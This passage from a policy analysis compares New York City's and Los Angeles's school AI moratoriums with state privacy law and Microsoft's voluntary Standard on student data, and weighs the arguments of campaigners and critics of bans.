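A district ban should be fairly safe from such efforts, because a district that turns off a chatbot is only deciding what to use in its own classrooms. In August, the US Department of Education similarly wrote to schools that limits on devices were ultimately a local decision, K-12 Dive reported.

A state law that governs what companies may do with data is more exposed to being overridden by Congress. Congress could decide that a rule like California's proposed training ban regulates AI developers and override it, unless Congress kept the exception for child safety. It would be less likely to override a promise Microsoft made voluntarily in a contract. If Congress did block state laws, the Standard would become more valuable to districts, even though both its signatories say they want legislation.

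The Trump administration has been inconsistent about AI in the classroom. Trump signed an order in 2025 to promote it throughout K-12 education, but in May 2026 the surgeon general's office recommended that schools limit screen time.

### Campaigns for longer bans

Campaigners in New York City asked for more than the city granted. Leonie Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, called for a pause twice as long as the city's. It would have stopped new contracts for any product that uses AI and paused products that mine student data, including ones that pupils never see.

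Clancy leads a separate group, Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces. A third group, the AI Moratorium Coalition, brings together teachers, students and parents. The groups had an opportunity in March 2026, when the city published draft guidance that left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. After a backlash, Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". By June, 29 of the 51 City Council members had signed a letter criticising the guidance for doing too little to involve parents and teachers or to address data privacy, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026).

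Schools Beyond Screens, a group of parents and teachers in Los Angeles, won limits on screen time and then called for a moratorium on AI. Its members came to the September meeting to ask for one, but rewrote their speeches at the podium to thank the district instead.

Fairplay proposes the longest pause. It wants schools to stop using all generative AI products for five years, until researchers can determine whether the products are safe for young people and good for their education. Unlike New York's moratorium, the pause would cover high schools and, if read literally, teachers' use of AI tools.

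A five-year pause would allow time for long-term studies, unlike a one-year pause. But if no school used a product, researchers would have to rely on evidence from other countries, laboratory experiments or children's use at home to learn how it affects pupils. A pause that exempted a few randomised trials would answer that question faster. New York's high school pilots are closer to this approach, although the city chose them for other reasons and has promised only a "limited evaluation plan".

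### One chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose a 13-year-old in eighth grade wants Microsoft's Study and Learn to comment on her history essay. The rules that apply determine whether she can use it and what happens to the essay.

New York City's moratorium would stop the student from using the tool in class. New York State's student privacy law, section 2-d of the Education Law, would let her use it if Microsoft had signed an agreement with the district on handling student information. Microsoft would also have to explain what data it collects and meet recognised security standards. The law forbids the sale of pupils' identifiable data, but it dates from 2014 and has no specific rule on training AI. The Standard would also let her use the tool, but would prohibit Microsoft from training on her essay, even with her name removed.

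| Question | City moratorium | State privacy law | The Standard, in an adopting district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she use the chatbot in class? | No | Yes, if Microsoft has signed a data agreement | Yes, unless the district turns it off |
| Can Microsoft train a model on an essay it already holds? | No rule | No specific rule; protects identifiable data | No, apart from the safety exception |
| Can her teacher use AI to plan the lesson? | Yes, with an approved tool | Yes, with a data agreement if it uses pupils' data | Yes |
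| Who acts if someone breaks the rule? | The city | The state education department or the district | The district or the Academy |
| How long does it last? | One school year | Until legislators change it | As long as the district's contract |

The moratorium gives a student the most protection from now on, because an essay she never types into the chatbot can't leak from it or be used to train a model. But it doesn't protect essays she typed in last year, while the Standard's training ban covers both past and future essays.

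The rules also work well together because a district can enforce a ban more easily if its supplier has to provide an off switch. Principle 4 requires one for educational AI products. Without one, New York would have to drop the whole program. Google, which has made no such promise, has refused to offer schools Search without AI summaries.

### Which demands a ban would meet

In September, Clancy told the *New York Times*, as Hidalgo recounts, that the policy existed because parents across the city had spoken out. But she also said that it "does not significantly change the material conditions" of children in the city's schools. She objected that the screen-time limits after second grade are only recommendations, and that high school students would be "guinea pigs for big tech" in the pilots.

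Her statement understates the effect of the moratorium, which removes AI tools from two-thirds of the city's pupils. But it helps to explain why she dismissed the Standard so strongly a few months later. She found even a ban inadequate because children would still spend the day on laptops, so a privacy contract was unlikely to satisfy her.

Michael Mulgrew, the president of the city's teachers' union, got most of what he asked for. He wanted trained teachers to review AI materials before the ban ended, and the city's coalition will include educators and union representatives. But the coalition will only make recommendations, so the city could lift the ban against the teachers' advice.

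The moratorium settles, for a year, Josh Golin's question of whether young children should use these products. But it doesn't provide the attorney general enforcement or the right for parents to sue that he wants, and the district still has to police its own suppliers. A ban also doesn't advance Elizabeth Laird's hope that more companies will sign or Amelia Vance's request for federal checks on companies' promises, because both concern products that schools continue to use.

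The largest gap in bans on student-facing AI is tools that only teachers use. A teacher in New York can no longer let her sixth graders talk to a chatbot, but she can use an approved tool to help her plan lessons around their work, so pupils' information may still reach an AI company. Claude for Teachers, which is for adults only, falls outside such a ban. The AI Moratorium Coalition wants tighter limits on staff use of AI, Mills Rodrigo reports. Until the city adopts them, a contract like the Standard remains useful because it protects what teachers enter about their pupils.

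New York City has also promised to review every technology tool in its schools, including each tool's effect on teaching, and to bar any that is not "mission-critical to learning". This review comes closer than anything in the Standard to meeting the demand for evidence of learning. But according to Samuels's policy page, the existing process reviews privacy and security, and the city is still developing its ability to evaluate whether a product teaches well.

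### The case against bans

Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise and used to lead Chicago's schools, called New York's decision a "knee-jerk reaction". He argues that richer children will learn to use AI at home while poor children fall behind. His argument is about familiarity with AI, so it doesn't depend on whether chatbots improve test scores.

This concern applies more to teenagers than to younger children. A seven-year-old who waits will have years to catch up, and unrestricted access at home may not be an advantage if it weakens learning, as it did in the trial in Türkiye. A 17-year-old in Los Angeles may finish school before the moratorium ends. New York's older students will get two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and its risks, but that won't do much to close the gap with classmates whose parents use AI every day.

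Janice Jackson, another former head of Chicago's schools, worries that sweeping bans will remove tools that help disabled pupils and English learners. New York's exceptions largely address this concern. The situation in Los Angeles is less clear, because Dale's report describes a filter that blocks anything categorised as an AI tool and mentions no exceptions. Federal law would still require the district to provide assistive technology included in a disabled pupil's plan, but English learners have no equivalent guarantee for a translation app.

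Some critics doubt that a ban can work. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, told Klein (2026) in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that generative AI is now "hard to disentangle" from ordinary software. Canva and PowerPoint use it to suggest layouts, and some predictive text now uses it too. Lee expects disputes over tools that nobody considered when writing the policy.

Most of PowerPoint's AI features are outside the Standard, and a ban can miss them too, because a district that looks for chatbots may not think to turn them off.

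Clancy calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try to ban AI because it is in everything. She is right that a partial ban can be worthwhile. A district that removes essay-writing chatbots has dealt with the use that most worries teachers, even if PowerPoint still uses AI to suggest layouts. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. But that finding also suggests that a school ban would have a limited effect, since students can take the same shortcut on their phones.

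Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, supports turning off the most troubling features but would prefer to let schools or communities decide. She says families' views vary too much for a single rule in a district as large as New York's. Local choice would also create similar schools with and without AI, which the city lacks. But each school would need the time and knowledge to judge dozens of products, and a small school has little power over a supplier.

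Jones and Clancy both hope moratoriums will push companies to build safer products. Microsoft's agreement came a week after the two bans, but the unions say they had been negotiating for months, so the bans can't have started those talks. Mamdani has offered suppliers a clearer incentive by saying the city will work with companies that do not yet meet its standards. That could work if the city publishes standards specific enough for companies to follow when building their products.

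Opponents of reactive bans fairly point to how quickly New York reversed its ban in 2023. The School Superintendents Association takes no position on state AI policies, but its chief advocacy officer, Noelle Ellerson Ng, said districts were trying to avoid a repeat of that ban, according to Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. Schools that bought an AI reading program, trained for it and then dropped it this autumn could have to work to bring it back next year. Still, the trials so far suggest that a year without AI tutors does little harm to younger pupils, which makes a temporary ban easier to defend for them than for high school students.

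### Do company standards help or delay new laws?

Microsoft presents the Standard as a stopgap until lawmakers act. The AFT said it had negotiated "in the absence of any meaningful federal and state rules", but this overstates the lack of rules, since Utah bans AI grading and New York has regulated schools' data contracts for more than a decade. Rules are lacking on training AI on pupils' work, which older privacy laws don't specifically address and which California legislators were still trying to ban in April.

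Golin fears that the agreement will "hoodwink policymakers." The clearest evidence of this would be a legislator who opposed a bill because Microsoft had already signed the agreement. Neither Sparks nor Common Dreams quotes such a legislator, but both reported on the agreement when it was new. New York City and Los Angeles announced their restrictions before the agreement became public, so neither could have relied on it as a reason for or against restricting AI.

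Three months is too short a time to tell whether the agreement has reduced legislators' interest in AI in schools. Some interest remained two weeks afterward, when New Jersey's bill on human teachers surfaced, but the Standard barely addresses that bill's subject. A better test will come in January, when Gounardes and Carroll have to decide whether to reintroduce their bills in New York, the home state of the Academy and of the union local that helped announce the Standard.

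Legislators can combine contracts and laws by requiring particular terms in every contract, as New York's privacy law already does. A Virginia measure on AI guidance for schools includes agreements that forbid the use of student data to train or improve outside AI models, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. If a state made terms like Principle 1 compulsory for every supplier, districts would no longer have to ask for them, and Google would have to accept them to keep its school customers there. Golin would still want regulators to enforce those terms, and Clancy would still want to know why her children need the software.
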